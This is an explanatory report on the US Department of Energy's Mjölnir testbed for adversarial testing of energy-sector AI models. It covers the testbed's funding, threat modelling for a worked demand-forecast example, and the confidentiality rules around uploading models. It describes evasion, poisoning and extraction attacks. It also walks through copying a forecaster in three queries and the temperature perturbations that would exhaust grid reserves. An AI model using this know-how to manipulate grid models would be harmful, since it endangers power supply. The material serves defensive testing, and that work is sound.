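# The Mjölnir AI Testbed: how energy-sector AI models are tested against attack

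## What the testbed is and who runs it

The Mjölnir AI Testbed is a platform on which utilities, vendors and researchers in the US energy sector can test their own AI models against attack. The US Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a DOE laboratory in California, and they launched it on 14 April 2026. Users upload a model and run adversarial tests, in which they attack the model and measure how far the attack misleads it or makes it leak information. In July 2026, CESER and LLNL added Stormbreaker, an extension for language models and AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps).

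Nearly everything public about the platform comes from the short blog post that announced it, the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Reporters covered the announcement within a day. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* explains that Mjölnir is named after the hammer of the Norse god Thor, and Edwards (2026) summarised the post for government contractors in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. Neither article added detail about how the platform works internally.

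DOE intends the testbed for electric utilities, grid operators, energy technology vendors, AI providers, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". It has not said what makes an organisation qualified. The announcement does not require anyone to use the testbed or to publish what they find there.

### What a user does and gets back

The procedure, as the Department of Energy describes it, is short. The user uploads a model, runs "a variety of adversarial tests", watches what the attacks do, and gets figures for how vulnerable the model is to manipulation and to leaks. From the results the user should learn:

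- how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely;
- how likely it is to expose sensitive or proprietary data;
- how it performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised something.

Incorrect and unsafe are different, although DOE mentions them together. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand that is four per cent too low is incorrect, but it is unsafe only if someone acts on it and the grid has too little spare capacity to absorb the mistake. Testing the model alone can measure the error, but judging the danger requires knowledge of the grid where the model is used. DOE writes that the platform helps users understand what attacks can do to "energy applications", but does not explain how it works out those effects from a model's errors.

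Exposed data is a concern because a trained model can retain traces of its training data. For a power company, that data may be customers' meter readings or confidential details of its network.

The hardest phrase to interpret is DOE's "perform when failures or compromises occur", which Edwards restated as the likelihood that the model will "degrade". The failure could be a dead sensor that leaves a gap in the model's inputs. The compromise could be an intruder on a machine that sends data to the model, or tampering with the model itself. Each would need a different test, and DOE has not said which of these tests the platform offers.

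Users can also compare models. DOE promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which model is most robust "and by what margin", so at least some of the output must be numerical. DOE also calls Mjölnir an "AI model assurance platform". In engineering, assurance means evidence that justifies relying on a system.

Mjölnir is a service for testing AI models that outsiders bring. The Department of Energy (DOE) also uses the name "AI testbed" for other things. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* covers dedicated testbeds at seven national laboratories. These are mostly computers on which researchers try out new AI hardware, and they range from single processors to systems of several hundred nodes. The two meanings overlap a little, because DOE teams also use testbeds at the laboratories for red teaming, which means attacking AI models to find their faults.

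### The models and the attacks

DOE limits the testbed to models that support "energy operations, planning, and grid management", which still covers much of what a power company runs.

Forecasting models predict electricity demand, or the output of wind and solar plants, hours or days ahead, and operators rely on these forecasts to decide which power stations to start. Fault detectors flag patterns in line and transformer measurements that suggest a failing part or a short circuit. Planning tools estimate how the grid would behave after a change. One use for them is the interconnection study, which a grid operator does before letting a new plant connect. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that DOE is paying for AI tools to speed up these studies and support operators in real time. Language models are the newest of these tools. They can search manuals, summarise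 procedures, answer an operator's questions and, when used as agents, take actions.

The harm a bad output does depends largely on how closely the model is connected to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as circuit breakers, in places like substations and power plants. Many models only advise a person, who can ignore the advice. Others feed their output into OT more directly. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that, as AI advances, some systems could change grid operations themselves.

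Researchers sort attacks on such models by what the attacker targets. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. In a data extraction attack, the attacker uses the model to learn private facts about it or its training data.

These terms come from the research literature. In the launch post, DOE writes only that adversaries may try to manipulate a model's behaviour or extract private information from it. Evasion and extraction fit that description. Poisoning also manipulates a model's behaviour, but the post does not make clear whether Mjölnir users can test for it.

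Researchers have demonstrated the threat, at least in the laboratory. Saman Zonouz leads a Georgia Tech group that studies the security of power systems and gets much of its funding from DOE. He calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid". Georgia Tech reports that his group has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. Attackers can also target the software a model depends on, and making the model resistant to manipulated data doesn't prevent this. Zonouz concludes that the goal should be a grid that keeps running safely when an AI system fails, because nobody can build an AI system that never fails.

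### CESER and Livermore

CESER is the part of DOE that deals with threats to the energy supply, including hackers and hurricanes. It carries out DOE's duties as the Sector Risk Management Agency for energy, so it is the federal government's main point of contact with the industry on how the industry protects itself. It also coordinates the federal response when a storm or an attack cuts off power or fuel. CESER pays for only 67 full-time staff, according to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and sends much of its budget to the national laboratories, which do the technical work.

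CESER already runs a testing programme called CyTRICS, which examines the hardware and software of industrial control systems for weaknesses an attacker could use and works with manufacturers to fix them. CyTRICS experts choose the most critical equipment and test it, whereas Mjölnir users, according to DOE, bring their own models and run the tests themselves. The quality of a Mjölnir result will therefore depend partly on how well the user chooses the attack.

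LLNL, founded in 1952, is much larger, with about 9,340 employees and an annual budget of about $3.7 billion, according to *Science and Technology on a Mission* (Antoun, 2026), presented to an industry workshop. It is one of DOE's 17 national laboratories. DOE owns it, and a company formed by the University of California, Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum operates it under contract. Its main work is nuclear weapons and national security. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* includes energy resilience in a list of AI applications that begins with strategic deterrence and the modernisation of the nuclear stockpile.

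### From a risk assessment to a testbed

CESER and LLNL had worked together on AI before. On 29 April 2024, DOE released a summary of an interim assessment of AI's benefits and risks for critical energy infrastructure, which it had prepared under an executive order from President Biden. CESER led the work with support from LLNL, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), and they identified adversarial attacks on AI as one of four kinds of risk. The next steps DOE announced that day were mostly consultation and research, and did not include a testbed.

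One appeared the following year, in the budget papers for fiscal 2026 (the year that began on 1 October 2025). CESER told Congress that its research division would move from "more traditional cybersecurity R&D" to "focused research on AI dominance" and to ways of operating through compromise, meaning keeping the power on while an intruder is still in the system. The same request, the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), introduced a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems, or AI-FORTS. The paragraph on AI-FORTS research, under a heading for which CESER requested $21.5 million, listed a "dedicated AI testbed" to "rigorously assess the security of AI deployments".

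AI-FORTS now has three pillars, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out:

- Secure From AI: defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, and developing the evaluation methods needed to anticipate them.
- Secure With AI: using AI to detect intruders, hunt for threats and help people respond to incidents.
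- Secure AI: hardening the AI that operates, controls or defends energy systems, because it can itself become a target.

Mjölnir fits best under the Secure AI pillar, which seems to have become more important over time. In the 2026 request, CESER described the programme's goals as securing the energy sector "for AI", "with AI" and "from AI", and mentioned the safety of the models themselves only in the sentence about the testbed. In the 2027 request, the Department of Energy listed the security of AI-based systems among the programme's main purposes and asked for money to develop "cybersecurity AI testbeds", now in the plural. Using AI for defence still gets plenty of attention. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), DOE officials credit AI with helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid.

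Mjölnir is very probably the testbed that CESER promised Congress as part of AI-FORTS, although the launch post does not mention the programme. The best evidence is the budget request, which placed a testbed with the same purpose inside AI-FORTS ten months before the launch. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes Stormbreaker as an extension of "CESER's Mjölnir AI testbed at LLNL" and directs interested organisations to the AI-FORTS mailbox.

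### The Genesis Mission

The programme that DOE did name at the launch is the Genesis Mission, its flagship effort to use AI in science. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14363, which he signed on 24 November 2025, and it involves all 17 national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The plan is to connect supercomputers, AI systems, experimental facilities and scientific data on one platform and, as Edwards reports, to double the productivity of US research within ten years. (DOE has since changed its vocabulary. In the Department of Energy's *One Year of the Genesis Mission* the term is "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier pages had AI.)

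In the launch post, DOE wrote that the testbed "progresses" the Genesis Mission and mentioned $293 million in funding for 26 national challenges, "to include ensuring cybersecurity for AI-driven tools". The $293 million is for a competitive call for research proposals, which DOE opened on 17 March 2026. DOE did not assign any of it to Mjölnir in the call's announcement or at the launch. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026), teams from laboratories, companies and universities could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, or for $6 million to $15 million over three years.

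Even the cybersecurity part is hard to trace. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists all 26 challenges, from fusion energy to nuclear cleanup, and none of their titles mentions cybersecurity, though it may well be part of one or more of them. The closest to Mjölnir's subject is "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy".

In practical terms, the mission matters to the testbed because it will produce models that need testing. The mission has grown quickly, and Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that it had moved on to a $5 billion round by July 2026. The tools for grid operators that Larson describes are the kind of AI a utility would want to attack in a testbed before using it in a control room.

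### Money and staff

CESER has taken on this work while its budget shrinks. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress for $150 million, a quarter less than the year before, and Congress provided $190 million. The 2027 request is again well below what Congress last provided. The figures below come from that request and, for AI spending, from the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which totals that spending by office.

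| | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESER's whole budget | $200.0 million | $190.0 million | $160.2 million |
| Part that DOE counts as AI | $33.5 million | $25.5 million | $17.8 million |
| CESER money for LLNL, all purposes | $42.8 million | $22.8 million | $26.1 million |
| Full-time staff paid by CESER | 73 | 67 | 67 |

CESER has announced a turn to AI, but oddly, its AI budget line falls by almost half in two years, and that line's share of the office's budget drops from about 17 per cent to about 11 per cent. Some of the fall may come from how DOE decides what to label as AI. Still, the figures are not evidence of a surge in AI security spending at CESER. DOE does not list Mjölnir's cost separately, and the LLNL line covers everything the laboratory does for the office.

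Democrats in Congress have criticized the wider cuts. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on a set of energy cybersecurity bills, Representative Rob Menendez asked Alex Fitzsimmons, CESER's acting director, whether the administration had fired or removed more than 3,500 DOE staff since taking office. "Sure, that's a fair number," he answered, according to CyberScoop's *CESER chief touts AI projects as congressional Dems point to federal cuts*. Democrats also objected to hundreds of cancelled or delayed grants from CESER and the rest of DOE, which they said had kept billions of dollars from utilities that could have spent some of it on cybersecurity. Frank Pallone called the bills "a drop in the bucket" compared with the reliability problems he blamed on Republicans. Republican Bob Latta, who chaired the hearing, asked whether CESER had the staff and resources to carry out the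 new duties in the bills, and Fitzsimmons said it did. Fitzsimmons also described AI-FORTS as a priority, saying that attackers are investing in AI too.

The 3,500 departures were from the whole department. CESER itself shrank much less, from 73 posts to 67, so the staffing numbers alone are not enough to refute Fitzsimmons. The complaint about grants is more relevant to the testbed because it concerns the utilities meant to use it. Attacking a model properly takes people who understand both machine learning and the grid, and a small rural utility that has lost a cybersecurity grant is unlikely to have them to spare, whatever Mjölnir itself costs.

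### What DOE has not published

The Department of Energy (DOE) has not published a list of the attacks that users can run at Mjölnir or defined the scores they receive. It has not said which file formats the platform accepts, whether it charges a fee, or how many users it has. DOE has also released no test results, not even anonymous ones. As of early December 2026, its latest public account of the testbed appears to be the Stormbreaker post of 16 July, which explains some methods for testing language models and agents but gives none of these details for Mjölnir.

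There are decent reasons to withhold some of this information. A public report that a named utility's fault detector fails under a particular attack would help attackers, and vendors will not upload their models if they expect the weaknesses to be published. These reasons do not justify withholding file formats, fees or the definitions of the scores. The missing definitions matter most to anyone holding a result, because a model that "passed" may have withstood a determined attacker with full knowledge of how it works, or only a few random disturbances. An outsider cannot tell which without the list of attacks and the definition of the score.

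How much use the testbed gets is equally uncertain. In its plans for 2027, the Department of Energy wants "additional industry engagement to leverage the testbeds", which suggests that it would like more users, though an agency might write that about almost any new service. There is more information about the tests themselves, because academic researchers have been attacking forecasters, fault detectors and language models for years and have published their methods in detail.

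## Choosing the model to test and the attacker to assume

A utility with several AI models has to decide which to test first, because each test takes up specialists' time, which is scarce. The order should depend mainly on how much harm a wrong output could do and who can change the model's inputs. The utility then has to write a threat model, a statement of what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a test result means little, because nearly any forecasting model will fail if the attacker is allowed to feed it any numbers they like.

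### What power companies now use AI for

The Department of Energy's summary of its 2024 risk assessment sorted the useful applications of AI in energy into ten categories. They range from planning and forecasting to maintenance, grid operation and attack detection.

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reports in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) that AI in Britain's energy sector went from early pilots to increasing operational use in the year after May 2025, including in forecasting and network operation. American utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting.

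Some systems already do more than forecast. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to find transformers that are close to failing, and the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, and add that companies are still cautious about letting AI run the grid without a person in the loop. That may change. Yu (2026), in *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review for the British government, recommends clear governance for AI as its autonomy increases.

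One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done with the data, and why. Such a utility also cannot say who might have tampered with the system's inputs, so it has to start by listing every AI model it uses, each model's data sources, and what happens as a result of the model's output. The list should include models inside purchased software, which are easy to miss.

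### Which risks an adversarial test covers

The 2024 assessment also divided the risks of AI into four categories: unintended failures, adversarial attacks on AI, attackers' use of AI, and compromise of the software supply chain. An adversarial test of an uploaded model covers attacks on AI but mostly doesn't cover the other three.

A model can fail without being attacked. For example, a forecasting model trained only on mild winters may be badly wrong in a deep freeze. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard guide to the terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not cover flaws of this kind. An adversarial test can happen to find one, because it searches for inputs that produce bad outputs. But testers usually keep that search close to normal inputs, so a good result is weak evidence about how the model will perform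 in weather absent from its training data. The utility needs to test rare conditions separately.

Attackers' own use of AI is even further from what a test of the forecaster covers. A criminal who uses a language model to write phishing emails or look for holes in a utility's network may never touch the forecaster. DOE places this problem under the Secure From AI pillar of AI-FORTS. The Stormbreaker extension is relevant, since DOE writes that operators can use it to determine how well AI can "be used in offensive or adversarial contexts", but uploading a demand forecaster to Mjölnir would not show them that.

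The supply chain is the least clear-cut of the four, because a model depends on a great deal of ordinary software whose flaws an attack on the model does not reveal. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories. The components behind the most severe vulnerabilities included the Linux kernel; OpenSSL, which encrypts network traffic; and TensorFlow, a common library for building models. Patching and code review are the remedies for such flaws. But if a supplier, or someone who has broken into one, tampers with the model itself, the hidden behaviour travels with the model into the testbed, where a test can at least look for it.

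None of this shows a utility which of its own models to worry about, so it has to rank them itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI risk assessments that agencies had prepared for each critical infrastructure sector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that all of them identified uses of AI, but none fully covered the six activities that GAO regards as the foundation of effective risk assessment.

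### Ranking the models

Stewart and colleagues offer a workable starting point. They took a dozen or so grid applications and considered what ten kinds of attack would do to each. They judged the damage by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, danger to life, harm to equipment, loss of private data and cost. Four of the applications serve as their worked example:

| Application | What false inputs could cause | Overall consequence |
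|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Maintenance that comes too early or not at all | Lowest |
| Checking other models against a central data store | Approval of a faulty model | Moderate |
| Fault location | Slower restoration of power | Moderate to high |
| Autonomous grid control | Part of the grid disconnects or reconnects when it should not | Highest |

Demand forecasting is not among the four, though the report describes elsewhere how false weather data could skew a forecast and leave the grid short of reserves. The report's longer table of attacks is useful as a source of ideas, but it should be read with some care because the row for cybersecurity operations describes false thermostat readings, which must belong to customer load management.

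They warn that an application ranked moderate at one company may rank high at another, depending on how each company uses it. A demand forecast, for instance, deserves a higher rank if software uses it to schedule power stations and nobody compares it with other forecasts.

Models should be ranked separately for the risk of leaking data. A chatbot that answers billing questions cannot cause a blackout, but it may handle thousands of customers' personal details, so it would rank near the top for data extraction tests and at the bottom for manipulation tests.

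This method ranks consequences but leaves out how easily an attacker could reach each model's inputs, and that ease varies a good deal. Measurements from a substation usually travel over the utility's own network, so an outsider has to break in before changing them. Weather forecasts come from another company. Readings from rooftop solar panels and home batteries pass through devices that customers own, and a public chatbot accepts text from anybody.

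Companies should usually rank models by consequence first and use ease of access to decide between models of similar consequence, rather than multiply the two into a single score. Consequence is the steadier measure because the harm a model can do changes only when the company changes what it uses the model for, while one stolen password or new data feed can change access overnight. Internal networks are also weaker barriers than they appear. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the coordinated attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 as evidence that attackers can turn access to computers into physical effects at scale.

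### An example forecaster

The rest is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a utility predicts tomorrow's peak demand, in megawatts (MW), with this formula:

Tomorrow's peak = 112 + 0.55 × yesterday's peak + 12 × forecast temperature in °C

If yesterday's peak was 960 MW and the forecast for tomorrow is 30 °C, the formula gives 112 + 528 + 360 = 1,000 MW. The temperature term is positive because this is summer and people run air conditioning.

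Both the utility and the formula are invented. Real forecasting models have many more inputs and are often neural networks, whose response to a change in one input can depend on all the others. The formula here is simple enough to check by hand, but it can still go wrong in the ways that matter for this example.

The forecaster is typically wrong by 20 MW in either direction on untouched inputs, which is called its clean error. The utility holds 50 MW of generating capacity in reserve against forecast error, so on a typical day it has 30 MW to spare. If demand exceeds the forecast by more than 50 MW, the utility has to find power elsewhere at short notice or cut some customers off.

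### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: to make the model's output wrong, to learn something private from the model, or to stop other people from using it. The Department of Energy's launch post covers the first two but does not mention attacks that make a model slow or unavailable. That omission hardly matters for a day-ahead forecast, where an hour's delay does no harm, but it would matter for a system that has to detect a fallen power line and cut the current before a fire starts.

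Making the forecast "wrong" is also too vague a goal to test. Pushing the example forecast up makes the utility pay for power stations it doesn't need, while pushing it down may leave the utility short of electricity on a hot afternoon. A test that reports only the size of the error doesn't distinguish between these errors, although most utilities would much rather waste some fuel than risk a shortage. If the threat model specifies the direction, testers can look only for errors that could cause a shortage.

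### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues take this to include knowledge of its design, its training data and any defences. In a black-box test, the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. Grey-box tests fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the type of model but not the numbers inside it.

Few real attackers start with full access, but testing with it shows how the model holds up in the worst case. If a competent white-box attack fails, an attacker who knows less will probably fail too. Surviving a black-box test is weaker evidence, because the attacker may only have run out of queries. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider could find it.

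The distinction nearly disappears for the example forecaster. Suppose the attacker can query it and see exact answers. They enter 960 MW and 30 °C and get 1,000 MW. They raise the temperature by one degree and get 1,012 MW, so each degree adds 12 MW. They return to 30 °C, raise yesterday's peak by 10 MW and get 1,005.5 MW, so each megawatt of yesterday's peak adds 0.55 MW. Subtracting 12 × 30 and 0.55 × 960 from 1,000 gives the formula's constant, 112. After three queries, the black-box attacker knows the whole formula. A large neural network would take far more queries to copy, and the copy might be imperfect, so a black-box threat model should state how many queries the attacker may make.

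How a utility acquired its model can determine whether it can run white-box tests or only black-box ones. Stewart and colleagues note that large utilities may build their own models, while smaller ones tend to buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to get them changed. A utility that has only a login to a vendor's forecasting service can run only black-box tests unless the vendor agrees to upload the model. Mjölnir users upload the model itself, so white-box tests should be possible there in principle, but DOE has not said whether the platform offers them.

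Two results are comparable only if the attackers had the same access to the model. A product that does well in a black-box test has not been shown to be more robust than one that does slightly worse in a white-box test.

### What the attacker can change

The last part of the threat model lists the inputs the attacker can change and sets a perturbation bound, the largest change the test allows to each input. This choice often has the greatest effect on the result.

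An attacker who can alter the forecast temperature by up to 2 °C could lower it from 30 °C to 28 °C, which would reduce the demand forecast by 24 MW to 976 MW. If the forecast was already going to be 20 MW too low that day, the total shortfall would be 44 MW. The reserve can cover that, so the model passes. If the test allows a change of 3 °C, the attack lowers the forecast by 36 MW and the shortfall reaches 56 MW, which is more than the reserve can cover, so the same model fails.

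Letting the attacker alter another input has a similar effect. If the attacker is still limited to 2 °C but can also lower yesterday's recorded peak by 20 MW, the forecast falls by another 11 MW and the shortfall grows to 55 MW.

The bound should therefore have a real basis, such as the input's normal error or, better, a check that the utility actually performs. Day-ahead temperature forecasts are often off by a degree or two, so a change of that size would not look odd. If staff compare the feed with a second weather service and investigate any difference above 2 °C, an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to keep within that limit. The testing software's default bound has little to do with the utility's exposure.

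Attackers can sometimes reach more than the live inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also consider attackers who control some of the training data, the model's internal parameters or the source code. Each kind of control needs a different kind of test, and a test that gave the attacker all of them at once would measure nothing. DOE has not published the threat models that Mjölnir supports or said whether users can set the attacker's limits themselves. Anyone who receives a score from the platform should ask about both.

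### A threat model for the example

For the example forecaster, half a page is enough:

- **Use:** Operators schedule tomorrow's generation from the forecast and hold 50 MW in reserve.
- **Goal:** The attacker wants the forecast to be too low on a hot day, so that the utility has too little power available.
- **Knowledge:** White-box. The attacker knows the formula and knows that staff investigate temperature differences above 2 °C.
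- **Reach:** The attacker has broken into the weather feed and can change the forecast temperature by up to 2 °C in either direction. Yesterday's peak, the training data and the forecasting software are out of reach.
- **Success:** Actual demand exceeds the forecast by more than 50 MW.

The white-box assumption is fairly realistic here, because an outsider with query access could quickly work out the formula. The assumption that yesterday's peak is safe from tampering is more doubtful. It is true while the figure comes straight from the utility's own meters over its own network. If the utility later collects the figure through a vendor's cloud service, an attacker might be able to alter it there, and the utility has to run the test again with both inputs open to attack.

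Testers need a separate threat model for an attacker who wants to copy the forecaster, perhaps to trade against the utility in the power market. This attacker's success depends on how many queries they can make and how precise the answers are, not on access to the weather feed.

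## Getting access, protecting the uploaded model and choosing where to test

The Department of Energy (DOE) has published no application form, terms of use or price list for Mjölnir, so a company that wants to test a model there has to start with an email. The launch post lists the intended users but gives no contact address. In a later post on Stormbreaker, DOE asks organisations interested in "engagement, demonstrations, or collaboration opportunities" to write to AI-FORTS@doe.gov, the address for the whole AI-FORTS programme. DOE has not said to send Mjölnir questions there, but Stormbreaker is an extension of Mjölnir, so whoever answers should be able to help.

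A vendor should also find out whether it can upload a model on its own or needs a utility as a partner. The launch post includes vendors among the intended users, but the Department of Energy's AI-FORTS page lists only national laboratories, utilities and other operators, universities and research institutes as current partners. That list may not be exact.

The Department of Energy (DOE) says that some of its other AI testbeds are open to outside researchers through the laboratory that hosts them, while some are available only through joint research with agencies, universities or companies. DOE has not said which arrangement applies to Mjölnir.

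### What a company hands over

A vendor's product is its model file, and anyone with a copy can run it, study it or build a competing model from it. Customers who only log in to a forecasting service never get that file, so uploading it to a laboratory can expose more than selling the service does.

The file may also contain traces of other people's data, so a utility that uploads a billing chatbot may be passing on customer details even if it sends no customer database. Other models reveal details of the grid that would help someone choose a target. A fault locator has to represent how lines connect and how long they are, and a planning model shows which lines would overload if another failed.

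The documents that go with a model can be more sensitive than the model. An attacker could work out the example forecaster's formula from a few queries, but not the two facts in its threat model: the utility's 50 MW reserve and the 2 °C difference above which staff investigate. An attacker who had those facts would know how far to push the forecast and how to avoid being noticed.

The utility can keep both facts to itself. It can ask for a test with a 2 °C perturbation bound without explaining where the bound comes from, receive the attacked error in megawatts, and compare that with its reserve internally. It does have to share some past temperatures and demand figures, because a tester needs them to measure the clean error. The results also need protecting, because they amount to a list of attacks that work.

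### Questions to settle before uploading

DOE has not published answers to any of these for Mjölnir:

- **Who holds the copy?** It could be on Livermore's own machines, on DOE's or in a commercial cloud.
- **Who sees the results?** Laboratory staff probably do, and CESER might. DOE also advertises comparisons between models without saying whether one company's model can appear in another company's comparison.
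- **How long does the testbed keep the model and the results?** The answer should cover backups. A weakness stays useful to attackers for as long as any customer still runs the old version.
- **Can the laboratory reuse the model?** Researchers may want to try new attacks on it or publish what they learn.
- **Can an outsider get any of it by asking?**

The last question arises because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a vendor's model would have a good claim to protection. A contractor runs Livermore, and for laboratories like this, DOE's FOIA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) generally let the public request any record that the contract makes government property, even when only the contractor has it. But if the record is technical data with commercial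 value, and the contractor certifies that disclosure would cause competitive harm, the public can request it only once the government itself has it.

A model that stays on a Livermore server may therefore be safer from a request than a copy or test report that Livermore forwards to CESER. Whether an upload becomes government property would depend on Livermore's contract with DOE and what the user signs.

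### Critical electric infrastructure information

Under federal law, DOE can give sensitive details of the grid stronger protection by designating them as critical electric infrastructure information (CEII), which exempts them from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. *Critical electric infrastructure information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out DOE's procedure. It applies to DOE's staff and contractors, who face sanctions if they knowingly leak CEII. DOE has not said whether it would treat a model uploaded to Mjölnir as CEII.

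Many models would not qualify, because CEII has to concern the bulk-power system, which includes the transmission network and the power stations needed to keep it reliable but excludes local distribution. A planning model of a high-voltage network is a good candidate, while a fault locator for neighbourhood lines is probably not. It would also be hard to argue that the example forecaster qualifies, since a forecast of total demand reveals little about any particular line or power station.

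A company also has to ask for the designation. It labels the sensitive material, separates it from the rest where it can, and applies to a coordinator in DOE's Office of Electricity, not CESER. DOE keeps the material non-public while it decides. Utility Dive reported that DOE proposed in 2018 to approve such requests automatically but dropped the idea from the final rule. A company whose request fails can ask DOE to return or destroy what it submitted voluntarily.

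A designation lasts five years, and the company can apply to renew it. DOE can still share the material during that time. Federal employees can get it for their work fairly easily, but an outside organisation normally has to show that the release serves national security and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before sharing the material, DOE normally gives the company at least ten business days' notice and holds a call to hear its concerns. DOE makes the final decision and can skip the advance notice in an emergency.

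Test results may need a separate request for the designation. Under the rule, DOE's employees or contractors apply when DOE generates the information. If a report produced at Livermore counts as DOE's information, the company would depend on the laboratory to apply and should get a written promise that it will before the test.

### The reliability standards

Utilities must also follow mandatory standards for the bulk-power system, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover BES Cyber System Information, where BES stands for bulk electric system. *BCSI in the Cloud* (Kitchens, 2024) defines this as information about the bulk electric system's computer systems that someone could use to get in without permission or to threaten their security.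 A device name or a single network address without context does not count. A demand forecaster probably contains no such information, but an intrusion detector trained on a control centre's network traffic might, and so might a chatbot that answers engineers' questions from security manuals.

CIP-011 requires a utility to identify and protect this information, and CIP-004 requires it to control who has access. NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023) explains how to meet both standards when another company stores the data. The utility remains responsible for compliance. A person counts as having access only if they can obtain the information and use it, so a technician who can copy an encrypted file but has no key does not have access.

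Encryption protects a model less during a test than in storage, because a testbed normally has to decrypt the model to run it. An administrator could then, in principle, both obtain and use what is inside. NERC's guidance is about cloud services and does not discuss AI testbeds, but it suggests evidence that a utility could also request from a laboratory, such as contract terms on confidentiality and independent audits of the provider's security.

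Many utilities may decide that uploading this information to the testbed isn't worth the trouble. Revised NERC standards that took effect in 2024 removed the main obstacle to keeping it in the cloud, yet a consultant writing on Energy Central sees little more use of the cloud for it than five years earlier. If utilities hesitate to store it with a commercial provider, clear rules alone are unlikely to persuade them to upload it to a testbed whose terms they have not seen.

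FERC approved new versions of both standards, CIP-004-8 and CIP-011-4.1, in its order of 19 March, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as 26 May 2026, which makes the deadline 1 July 2028, although the article prints 1 April. Utilities can switch earlier on one of three dates. The first was in late November 2026, so two neighbouring utilities may now be following different versions.

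### Agreements with a national laboratory

Outside companies usually work with a DOE laboratory under one of several standard contracts. Idaho National Laboratory lists eight kinds of arrangement and warns that not every laboratory offers all of them. DOE has not said which one Mjölnir users sign, but four are worth knowing about before contacting a laboratory.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that partners often sign a non-disclosure agreement before any substantive technical discussion. The first email to AI-FORTS should therefore describe the model only in general terms, such as "a neural network that forecasts demand a day ahead".

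A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is for joint research. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the company has to contribute labour, equipment or services even if it also pays the full cost, and it can keep the rights to its own inventions. The confidentiality terms depend on where the information came from. The laboratory's *LBNL Model CRADA* (2018) defines proprietary information as material that a company developed at private expense outside the agreement and marked as proprietary. A vendor that built its forecaster partly with a federal grant would need to check whether the model qualifies.

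The Department of Energy (DOE) recently extended how long information produced in the joint work can be protected from public release. Its *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016) allowed up to five years of protection. The July 2026 version, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), allows up to 30 years, far longer than any forecasting model is likely to stay in use.

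CRADAs take time at Livermore because the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that oversees the laboratory, has to approve them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *INFUSE CRADA Best Practices* (2024), a set of slides for a fusion energy programme, mentions an additional review for foreign partners where needed. It also advises keeping proprietary details out of the statement of work, even under a non-disclosure agreement. For an AI test, those details would include the model's design and the utility's reserve margin.

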